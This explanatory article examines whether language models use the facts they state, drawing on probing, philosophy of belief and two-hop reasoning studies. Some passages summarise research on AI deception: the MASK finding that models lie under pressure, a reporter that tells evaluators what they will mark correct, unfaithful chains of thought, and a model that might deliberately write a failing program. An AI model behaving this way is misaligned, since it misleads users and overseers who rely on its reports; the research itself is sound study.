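# Consistency between the facts a language model states and the facts it uses

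## Asking for a fact and watching it used

A researcher can test whether a language model has a particular fact by asking for it, or by setting another question or task that the model can get right only by relying on the fact. The two tests often disagree. For example, a model may give the correct baking temperature for a recipe and then write a program that heats the oven to a different one.

A stated fact is the answer a model gives when someone asks for the fact directly. A used fact is one that the model's answer to another question, or its action, depends on. A downstream task is a question or job whose correct result depends on a fact that the user does not ask for in the prompt (the text the user supplies). A readout is any procedure for inferring what a model holds true from what it does. Direct questions and downstream tasks are both readouts.

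### Where a model's facts come from

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how a language model processes the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" includes information about the "New" before it. A small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and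 repeats the computation to get the next one.

A language model predicts the next word using only the numbers at the last token in the last layer. What it has stored about Louisiana can't change that word unless it affects those numbers, which suggests how a model could have a fact and still write as if it did not.

The stored part is in the weights, the numbers that govern all these computations. In pre-training, developers show the model the start of a passage, let it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. A model that has had to continue many sentences about Kenya ends up with weights that favour "Africa" in the right places, without anyone entering that fact directly. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of selected material, often with people's ratings of the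 model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to teaching a student through practice and feedback. The facts stored in the weights during training are the model's parametric knowledge.

Researchers partly understand how a model retrieves such a fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the usual account with the name Michael Jordan. Attention combines the first name and surname at the token "Jordan", the combination activates an internal feature for the man, and the MLP weights attached to that feature add what the model has learned about him. The paper presents this as an idealised case, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the layers involved differ between model families. Early MLP layers were key in GPT-type models, while early attention layers mattered more in Alibaba's Qwen models.

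A model can also take a fact from the prompt. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases. The question "Which continent is Kenya located in?" doesn't include the continent, so the model has to get the answer from its weights. A separate task supplies invented records, such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", and asks for the first or the second marker, so the model only has to select the answer from the prompt. Most real requests mix the two sources. Someone who wants an oven program may paste in the oven's manual, and the model then takes the command names from the manual and the baking temperature from its weights.

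The same researchers also edited the internal state of a small Qwen model partway through its 36 layers. In early layers, they could read off which country the question named, but their edits there had no detectable effect on the answer. Somewhat later, while the model was still working out the continent, reversing the same signal changed both the continent information and the answer. So it may be possible to find information inside a network before the network uses it.

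Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant gains in mathematics, coding and science to this practice. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so once it has written down a baking temperature, that temperature acts like a fact in the prompt. This makes the fact easier to use, but it also makes the test harder to interpret, because a model that begins its reasoning with the temperature has in effect answered the direct question before starting the job. The written reasoning also doesn't establish which facts the model used. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a chain of thought is not always faithful to the process that produced the answer.

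### Tests of use

Direct questions are easy to ask, but a model can pass one by repeating a familiar sentence. A multi-hop question makes that harder by requiring several facts in sequence. To say where a novel's author was born, a model needs the author's name, which the question omits, and then the birthplace. Inferences and estimates test a fact less directly. To check whether a model uses the claim that a certain pastry bakes at low heat, one can ask how much electricity a bakery that makes only that pastry would need. In an action test, the model does something with consequences, such as writing code or moving through a simulated room. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) combined practical tasks, causal questions and rough estimates, and one of its tasks was a real version of the oven program.

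None of these tests isolates a single fact. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) deals with a neighbouring case, in which a model reads a story and must either identify what a character believes (an explicit question) or work out what follows from that belief, for example what the character will do (an applied question). The measure is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

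A model that gets 90% of both kinds of question right and a model that gets 20% of both right each have a gap of zero, so the paper reports the two accuracies along with the difference. Applied questions also require common sense and causal knowledge, so a model can fail them even if it understands the character's belief. Similarly, a model can write a faulty oven program because it confused Celsius with Fahrenheit. The difference between two averages also doesn't show whether the model used a particular fact it stated. To find that out, someone has to ask the model for the fact and then check whether it uses that same fact.

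### Four outcomes for one fact

Suppose a researcher asks a model, in a fresh conversation, at what temperature meringues bake. In another fresh conversation, the researcher asks for a program for an oven with a meringue button, and gives the commands for heat and timer but leaves out the temperature. Meringues suit this test because they bake at about 100°C, much cooler than most things. If the researcher used a cake that bakes at 180°C instead, a model that knew nothing about that cake could still get the number right, because so many recipes use 180°C.

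| Answer to the direct question | What the program does | Outcome for the fact "meringues bake at 100°C" | Question that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100°C | Heats to 100°C | Stated and used | Does the program depend on this fact, and would it change if the fact changed? |
| 100°C | Heats to 180°C | Stated but not used | Did the fact fail to come up during the coding, or did it come up and leave the program as it was? |
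| "I don't know", or 180°C | Heats to 100°C | Used but not stated | Is the model withholding the fact, or does the direct question fail to bring it out? |
| 180°C | Heats to 180°C | Neither | Does the model lack the fact, or does it hold a false one in its place? |

When the model states 100°C and the program heats to 100°C, the two might not rest on the same fact, because the program might come from a memorised recipe that would stay the same if the model's answer to the direct question changed. Even two models that agree on both tests can differ in how firmly they hold the fact. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared how models revise a prediction after new evidence when the prediction came from a written-out list of observations and when it came from a summary of such a list. In models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary counted for as much as a few dozen listed observations,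 whether it reported 8 observations or 64. The paper counts two states as holding the same belief only if they agree in every readout, both now and after the same new evidence.

The outcome with the most evidence is that a model states a fact but doesn't use it. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) asked eight models directly which identity goes with a given context, then gave them decisions that should depend on the same association. Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, picked the associated identity on 89% of the direct prompts but 26% of the decisions. The gap also appeared in the base models, which had only been pre-trained, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Fine-tuning might still account for part of the gap in fine-tuned models, if it taught them not to base decisions on a person's identity.

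The facts in that experiment came from the weights, whereas Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested facts in the prompt. They had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small text maze with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that something blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. These cases are only illustrations, and the researchers obtained the reports in separate runs, so asking for a report may have drawn out information that played no part in the move.

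They also measured the mismatch over 3,194 moves. For each move, they decoded the model's information about its situation from its internal state, inferred from its choices which positions it favoured, and used these estimates to calculate how much less value the chosen move had than the best available one. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The decoded location became less accurate, though. On situations new to the decoder, it was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the information without improving the information. However, the loss figures depend on inferred preferences that predicted unseen moves poorly, with 29.2% correct before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

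*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that discusses how models reason about other minds, lists three possible reasons a model might state a fact but not use it: the model lacks the capacity, has it but does not use it spontaneously, or represents the information without connecting it to its choice of action. In the oven example, adding a reminder to the coding prompt to check the right heat for meringues would help tell these apart. If the program then heats to 100°C, the model had the fact and needed a cue.

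When a model uses a fact that it doesn't state when asked, it may be concealing the fact, but there are more ordinary explanations. The wording of the direct question may not trigger the association, or fine-tuning may have taught the model to decline certain questions. The model may also have reproduced an oven program from its training data that happened to contain the temperature, in which case it copied the number along with the rest of the program.

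If the model gives 180°C on both tests, it neither states nor uses the correct fact. But the four labels apply to one fact at a time, and the same behaviour counts as stating and using the false claim that meringues bake at 180°C. Failing both tests can therefore be a sign of a consistent mistake. A further test, such as asking for the electricity bill of the meringue bakery, is needed to distinguish a model that holds the wrong temperature from one that falls back on a common number.

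### What this means for honesty

Suppose the model answers 180°C to the direct question. The answer is false, but whether it is dishonest depends on what the model holds true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it, and distinguishes this from inaccuracy, which is having a false belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest when a prompt gave them a reason to lie (−0.60). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

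It is hard to learn which facts a model uses by asking it directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI weather reporter that developers train by checking its answers about temperature, rain and wind. Then someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which the developers could not check during training. An honest reporter gives its best guess. Another reporter, equally good on everything the developers checked, gives whatever answer a human evaluator would mark as correct. The researchers prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct.

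Ren and colleagues test what a model believes by asking about the same point three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief". This catches a model that gives way under pressure but tells the truth without it. Smith and colleagues object that a model can keep up a lie under this questioning too. They also found that changing the prompt may change what the model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, it insisted so persistently that they thought this was better described as a changed belief than as a lie. A contradiction between two conversations does not show which answer was sincere, or whether both were.

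How a model uses a fact is also evidence of what it believes, and philosophers have long argued that guiding action is part of what belief is. If a model says that meringues bake at 180°C but writes an oven program that heats to 100°C, the program is evidence about its beliefs that isn't just another assertion. For this reason, Smith and colleagues see agents that take real actions as a possible way forward, but they warn that an action reveals a belief only to someone who knows the agent's goal. A dog's goal is easy to guess when it finds unattended food, but a language model's goal is often harder to guess. A program that burns the meringues may come from a model that has the temperature wrong, or from one that has it right and is trying to write a program that fails.

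## Whether using a fact is what makes it a belief

An oven program is evidence of what a model believes only if guiding action is part of what a belief does. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, thought it was. In *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript from 1929, he treated even a general law as a rule for future judgements. Someone who accepts that all Fs are Gs is prepared to regard the next F as a G. By that standard, anyone who accepts that meringues bake at about 100°C should apply that temperature to the next meringue, whether it comes up in a quiz or in a coding job. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's philosophy, quotes his description of a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". According to the essay, he distinguished such beliefs from mere habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful.

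Ramsey (1931) also proposed a way to measure belief. *Truth and probability* treats a person's degree of belief as a disposition that shows in their willingness to act or accept bets. Roughly, someone who would pay up to 75p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain. This method works because people want the money. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect its winnings, and might not care about money if it could. A model's response to an offered bet therefore amounts to an answer to a question about betting.

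### Beliefs between yes and no

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats saying and doing as parts of one pattern. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, feel surprised if the beer is gone, and conclude that there is something in the fridge. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and how close is enough depends on why one wants to know. No single disposition is necessary, just as a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. No single disposition is sufficient either. Even sincere agreement with a sentence doesn't guarantee belief, since people sometimes agree to things they don't understand.

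Some people match only part of the stereotype for a belief. Schwitzgebel's example is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. When she talks about a male anarchist, though, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. She believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. She is sure of herself in both situations, so this isn't a case of middling confidence. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all of Ellen's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

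A model that states the right temperature but writes a program with the wrong one looks much like Ellen, and on this account it may be a mistake to ask which of the two is its real belief. However, the account only partly applies to models, because some of Schwitzgebel's dispositions are conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised at an empty fridge. He relies on these experiences in hard cases. He discusses imaginary creatures who can't act in any way on their beliefs about the weather, and counts them as believers partly because of what they experience. We can't assume that a language model experiences anything. Without experience, the only evidence is what the model says, what it does and what conclusions it draws, so failures to draw conclusions matter more for a model than for a person.

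### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network instead. They argue that a language model's behaviour gives limited evidence, but that researchers can inspect and alter every number in its computations. They hope to find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to generate text. The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that receives part of the network's internal state while the network processes a sentence. The probe uses only that state to predict whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

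Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether such a tag is a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A tag can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the tag is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. If the tags were mostly wrong, they couldn't help to explain why the model performs so well. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before moving on to subjects like monetary policy. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When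 Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

A coherent set of tags is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" also has to work when "and" joins the two. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer doesn't hold that it is both even and odd. However, coherence alone is too weak to identify belief. Tags for what most Westerners believe could also be coherent, and the model might be tracking popular opinion without sharing it.

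Uniformity requires a model to use the same internal code in every subject, so that a probe built on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. This would let researchers identify a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence so far is somewhat discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal direction separating true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, and think better methods may reveal a common code that simple probes miss. But a uniform code needn't represent truth, since a model could mark sentences as formal or informal in the same way whatever their subject.

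To meet the standard of use, the tag has to affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, then asking again after changing the suspected tag from true to false inside the network. If such changes systematically make the answers worse, the model was relying on the tag.

But many things other than beliefs affect a model's output. If researchers change a model's internal representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should go on to write "is" instead of "are", but no one would call that representation of number a belief. The effect of a belief also depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a liar as much as a truth-teller, though the two will write different things. A test of use can show that a tag affects the output,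 but the other standards are needed to show that it is a tag for truth.

### Two meanings of "use"

Marks and Tegmark changed the tag for "Paris is in France" to see whether the model's answer to a direct question about that sentence would change. A change would show that the tag affects what the model states, but not that the model would rely on the same tag when planning a train journey to Paris. So "use" can mean that an internal representation causes the output, or that a fact shapes the model's behaviour on other tasks, and a model can pass a test for one but fail a test for the other.

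Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a test that covers both, using a drastically simplified network. Someone tells the model that it is raining and that they want to stay dry, and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends the newspaper. The intervention shows that the answer depended on this representation, even though the question was not about what umbrellas do.

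A system's behaviour can also follow a pattern that nothing inside the system represents. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that a piece behind it can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if the program searches through possible moves and has no representation of a discovered attack.

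They also describe a table that stores a response to every prompt. Such a table could contain the right temperature for meringues and, in a separate entry, a matching oven program, with no link between the two. A researcher could find that the entries were unconnected only by changing the first and seeing that the second stayed the same.

### Predicting behaviour or looking for a cause

Whether the chess program believes anything about discovered attacks depends on one's theory of belief. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Programmers often attribute beliefs in this way. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini "thinks" a project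 uses one Python tool when the project uses another, and fix the problem by adding a line about it to the prompt.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote a stricter version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Philosophers call this position interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder turn it into a statistical test of whether a single inferred degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many differently worded questions.

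Representationalists disagree, holding that to believe something is to have an internal structure that stands for it, perhaps a sentence in a private language of thought. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) describes the dispute in Schwitzgebel's terms. A "superficial" account identifies a belief with a pattern in behaviour and other surface phenomena, while a "deep" account identifies it with whatever causes the pattern. For a representationalist, the right internal structure is both necessary and sufficient for belief. Smith and colleagues think it might be sufficient but is not necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein take a position between these. They accept that on many theories a belief needs no internal representation, but they think it wouldn't be very useful to credit a language model with beliefs if it had no internal representations that met their standards.

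These theories differ on what a model believes if it states 100°C for meringues but writes a program that heats them to 180°C. A representationalist can say that the model believes 100°C but didn't use that belief when writing the program. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is partway between believing and not believing it. An interpretationist would attribute whichever belief best predicts everything else the model does. If a belief in 100°C predicts its quiz answers, a belief in 180°C predicts its programs, and no single belief predicts both, the model may have no definite belief about the temperature for meringues.

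The theories agree more about what to do next, since each gives a reason to test whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. A representationalist would also want to change the stored fact and see what else changes. Neither test can make a belief perfectly precise. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no answer to whether they believe it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket. Similarly, a working oven program doesn't settle whether the model believes that meringues bake at exactly 100°C or somewhere between 90 and 110.

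### When a model only talks

Smith and colleagues argue that it is difficult to check a chat model's words against its actions. The best evidence that a person is deceiving others is that they act against what they say. A chat model produces only text, so when it contradicts itself, it has only made two conflicting assertions.

Agents that take real actions would ease the difficulty, but it can also be answered for chat models. A model states a fact when the question asks for it, and uses the fact when it is needed to answer a question about something else. Asking for an estimate of a meringue bakery's electricity bill therefore tests whether the model uses facts about how meringues are baked, even though its answer is only words.

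An example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle shows a weakness in this reply. Ryle wrote that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to say so without hesitation, and also to skate warily, to shudder and to warn other skaters. Wary skating is good evidence of what someone believes because a person who is wrong about the ice may drown. A chat model loses nothing by badly estimating an electricity bill. If its stated temperature and its estimate disagree, that is good evidence that the fact isn't connected to the calculation, but weak evidence about which answer is sincere.

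### People also fail to use what they believe

If failing to use a fact meant not believing it, people would believe much less than they think they do. Schwitzgebel says he would recognise the surnames of many people he knew at college, and could confirm or reject a suggested one, but couldn't always recall the name or act on it without a cue. His later paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* considers people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. He regards them as in between believing and not believing that the races are equal. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder say that all the contradictions researchers find in language models' judgements also occur in people.

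Schwitzgebel's account allows for this by distinguishing failures that count against a belief from failures that have another explanation. Suppose Joe has beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a guest. If he is stingy, or if speaking would set off a bomb, his silence isn't evidence about what he believes. If he has no such reason and denies having any beer, he probably doesn't realise it is there. The two kinds of failure differ partly in how likely they are to recur in other situations. Once the guest has left, a stingy Joe will drink the beer, but a Joe who doesn't know about it won't.

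The same reasoning applies to models. A wrong oven program is weak evidence against belief if the model uses the right temperature in its estimates, in its advice to cooks and in programs for other ovens, but much stronger evidence if the model gets the temperature wrong in all of these. The failure may also come from not knowing a related fact. Joe might know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not think that Budweiser is a beer, and a model might know how to bake meringues but not recognise that a recipe under another name is for meringues.

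Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule can separate excused failures from the rest, and he thinks the answer depends partly on the purpose of the question. His example is a child who remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were religious refugees or warriors. For a quiz on dates, it is fair to say she believes that they landed there in 1620. Similarly, a model that always states the right temperature for meringues but never uses it could count as believing it for the purposes of a quiz but not for running a kitchen.

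Schwitzgebel says there would be little point in talking about belief if cases like Ellen's were the norm. The concept is useful, he says, because people who fit part of the pattern usually fit the rest. A model can therefore still be described as a believer if the facts it states and the facts it uses occasionally differ, but the description would be useless if they differed across most of what it knows. Researchers use the term "belief depth" for how fully a model believes a claim they have implanted in it, which also treats belief as a matter of degree.

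### Which thing holds the belief

When Ellen contradicts herself, one person is clearly doing it, but with a language model it is unclear what the believer is. It might be the weights, which are the same in every conversation, or one instance of the model, meaning the weights together with the text of a particular conversation, or a persona, a character that the model adopts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model starts each conversation in the same state, so whatever it learns from a user lasts only until the conversation ends.

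Models drop some personas more easily than others. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini the elaborate roles from the MASK honesty benchmark, then told it that it could stop role-playing and describe itself. It almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini, but it did so less often when they had told it that it was Qwen. The MASK roles may not change what Gemini believes, just as playing a doctor doesn't give an actor false medical beliefs.

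Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the conversation. They gave Gemma (12 billion parameters) and DeepSeek 3.2 three kinds of uncertain cases: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. They had the model write several separate chains of thought for each case, then drew several independent probability estimates from the end of each chain. This gave 750 estimates per model for each kind of case. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case was due to which chain of thought it had started from.

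Estimates from one chain of thought still helped to predict decisions made after a different one, though estimates from the same chain usually predicted them better. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's. Reasoning could go either way on their cases, so a stored fact such as the temperature for meringues probably varies less from one conversation to the next.

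If researchers compare stated and used facts by asking for the temperature in one conversation and the oven program in another, they are comparing two instances, and a mismatch might mean only that the two reasoned differently. If they ask for both in the same conversation, the model can copy the temperature from its earlier answer. Smolin and Wilder avoided both problems by branching a conversation after a single chain of thought and putting each of 16 questions to a separate copy. Researchers could likewise ask one copy for the temperature and another for the program. The copies would be identical up to the split, and neither would contain the other's answer.

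## Two-hop questions and the gap between knowing and combining

A two-hop question is a multi-hop question that chains two facts, such as "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" John Boyne wrote the novel, and he was born in 1971. Boyne, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that links the two facts.

To test whether a model can combine two facts it knows, a researcher asks it who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and, in a fresh conversation, when John Boyne was born. If both answers are right, the researcher asks in a third conversation when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, and tells the model to give only the answer. A model that replies "1971" may have combined the two facts inside the network without writing an intermediate step, which researchers call latent composition. A model that replies "1965" has stated both facts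 but failed to use at least one of them.

The instruction is meant to stop the model from writing the author's name first, but chat models often add explanations anyway. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore turned each question into a fill-in-the-blank sentence and told the models to write only the missing words (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2024). They also discarded any correct answer in which the model had named the bridge entity first.

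### Measuring the gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and found that the models kept failing combined questions whose two parts they could answer. Those models are long obsolete, but later studies still use the measure:

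compositionality gap = pairs of facts stated correctly but combined wrongly ÷ all pairs of facts stated correctly

The formula leaves out any pair that includes a fact the model doesn't have. A model that thinks someone else wrote the novel will probably get the birth year wrong too, but that error doesn't show whether it can combine facts.

Papers use different denominators when they report the gap between knowing two facts and combining them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 two-hop questions. The model states both facts correctly for 600 of them, but gets the combined answer wrong for 240 of those 600. The gap is 40% of the pairs the model knows, or 24% of all the questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define the gap as a share of all examples, but the percentages they report are shares of the known pairs.

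Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, divide the number of failures to combine by the number of wrong answers instead. If the model in the example also missed the other 400 questions, it made 640 errors, and the 240 failures to combine are 38% of them. This share can rise as a model improves. A model that made ten errors in 1,000 questions, all on pairs it knew, would have a share of 100%. Below, "gap" means the share of known pairs that the model fails to combine, unless the text says otherwise.

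### Failures that come from chance

Even with the right denominator, a single round of questions can show a gap in a model that combines facts perfectly. Suppose a model recalls a fact correctly with probability 0.8 each time it needs one, whether the question is direct or combined. A researcher asks for each fact once and keeps the pairs that the model gets right. To answer the combined question, the model has to recall both facts again, and it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The researcher then reports a gap of 36%, all of it caused by recall errors.

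One right answer doesn't prove that the model will recall the fact every time, so the researcher can ask every question many times. Twenty attempts at each single question give an estimate of how often the model recalls each fact. The product of the two estimates is the success rate to expect on the combined question if combining adds no difficulty. In the example, the expected and actual rates are both 64%, so the corrected gap is zero. If the model succeeded only 32% of the time, it would be failing in half the cases where it recalled both facts.

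Another remedy is a stricter entry test that keeps only facts the model states correctly ten times out of ten. A fact with a recall rate of 0.8 passes about 11% of the time, and a pair of such facts about 1% of the time. A fact with a recall rate of 0.99 passes about 90% of the time. The remaining pairs are reliable, but they consist of the facts the model knows best, so the result may not hold for other facts.

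Some researchers apply the multiplication to average scores. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) did this with pairs of school maths problems in which the answer to the first is a number in the second. The expected accuracy on the pairs is the accuracy on the first problems times the accuracy on the second problems, and the gap is how far the actual accuracy falls below that. Some cheaper models did about as well as others on the original problems but much worse on the pairs.

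Averages can also hide a gap. If a model knows both facts for 80% of books and neither fact for the rest, it scores 80% on each set of single questions. Multiplying these scores gives an expected 64% on the combined questions, but a model that always combined the facts it knew would get 80%. If the model scored 64%, the calculation would show no gap, even though the model had failed to combine a fifth of the pairs it knew. Estimating recall separately for each question avoids this.

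Many studies have the model pick its most probable token every time, so the same prompt gives the same answer. But the model may still recall a weakly stored fact under one wording and not another, and the combined question always uses a new wording. Repeated sampling therefore has to vary the wording as well.

Grading can also inflate the gap, if a marking program rejects a right answer in an unexpected form. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often models solve the intermediate steps of a maths problem but not the whole. This happened in 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to errors in grading or format. Excluding those errors lowered the range to 24–37%. The paper also reports eight more attempts at each of 18 families where an audit had found genuine failures. In one family, a model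 solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts but never the whole problem, even with the correct intermediate answers in the prompt. Eight failures in a row are unlikely to be bad luck, and the problem was solvable, since the small open model gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Unlike chance errors, which make the gap look too large, shortcuts make it look too small. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using both facts. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But a model trained on many pages that mention both Johansson and the United States could give that answer without retrieving the year. It might also write "United States" because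 sentences about countries often end that way.

Yang and colleagues built a set of questions that makes both shortcuts unlikely. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose pairs in which each fact is well known but the combination rarely comes up. Then they removed every question whose starting point and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They used documents from six public training collections because most developers don't publish their training data. They also removed questions in which the name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

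To catch guesses, the researchers asked the model each question again without the part that identifies the person or place. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the birth year of Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress born in 1921. The model correctly answered Albert Einstein, but gave the same answer when the question said only "in the year", so they excluded the question. This filter removes only correct answers, some of which may not have been guesses, so the resulting scores are probably slightly too low.

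They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions and reported how often each one combined the pairs of facts it knew, which is one minus the gap. The two best scores were 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, both 2024 models. Scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 82.6% of known pairs and GPT-4o on 84.5%. When it was a year, they succeeded on 6.7% and 5.7%.

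In one failure of the second kind, a model stated that Nyenrode Business University opened in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. When the researchers asked who won the prize in the year the university opened, the model named Albert Camus.

About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, because the search for shared documents eliminated most of the others. The overall scores of around 8% therefore reflect almost entirely year questions, and the same models would have scored above 80% on a set made up mostly of country questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear in combination more often in pre-training data, but they haven't tested this. To check whether the country results came from shortcuts that their filter had missed, they also removed questions whose starting point and answer appear together in Google Search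 results. The success rate fell by an average of only 3% of its value in the five models that still had enough questions.

For one model, OLMo 7B, they could rule out the first shortcut completely, because its developers published all of its training data in order. They looked for questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in that data. In 110 cases, OLMo stated both facts correctly at some point in training and did not seem to be guessing. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in 13 of these, and in 12 of the 13 it began to do so only after learning both single facts. These numbers are small, but they are good evidence that a model can learn to combine facts through ordinary pre-training.

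Shortcuts strongly affect the measurements. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, average success was about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also found that for 85% of the celebrity questions Press and colleagues had used, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. The GPT-3 models may have answered some of these questions by association, in which case their true gap was larger than the measured one.

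### Invented facts

Tests on real facts always leave some doubt about shortcuts, because outsiders can't search all the training data of a model like GPT-4o. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by making up 693 chains of facts about fictional couples. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these facts.

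For 450 of the chains, the training material also included a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models how to handle such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the two single facts, each in 30 wordings and never together in the same document. The researchers then asked the models the combined questions about those 243 chains.

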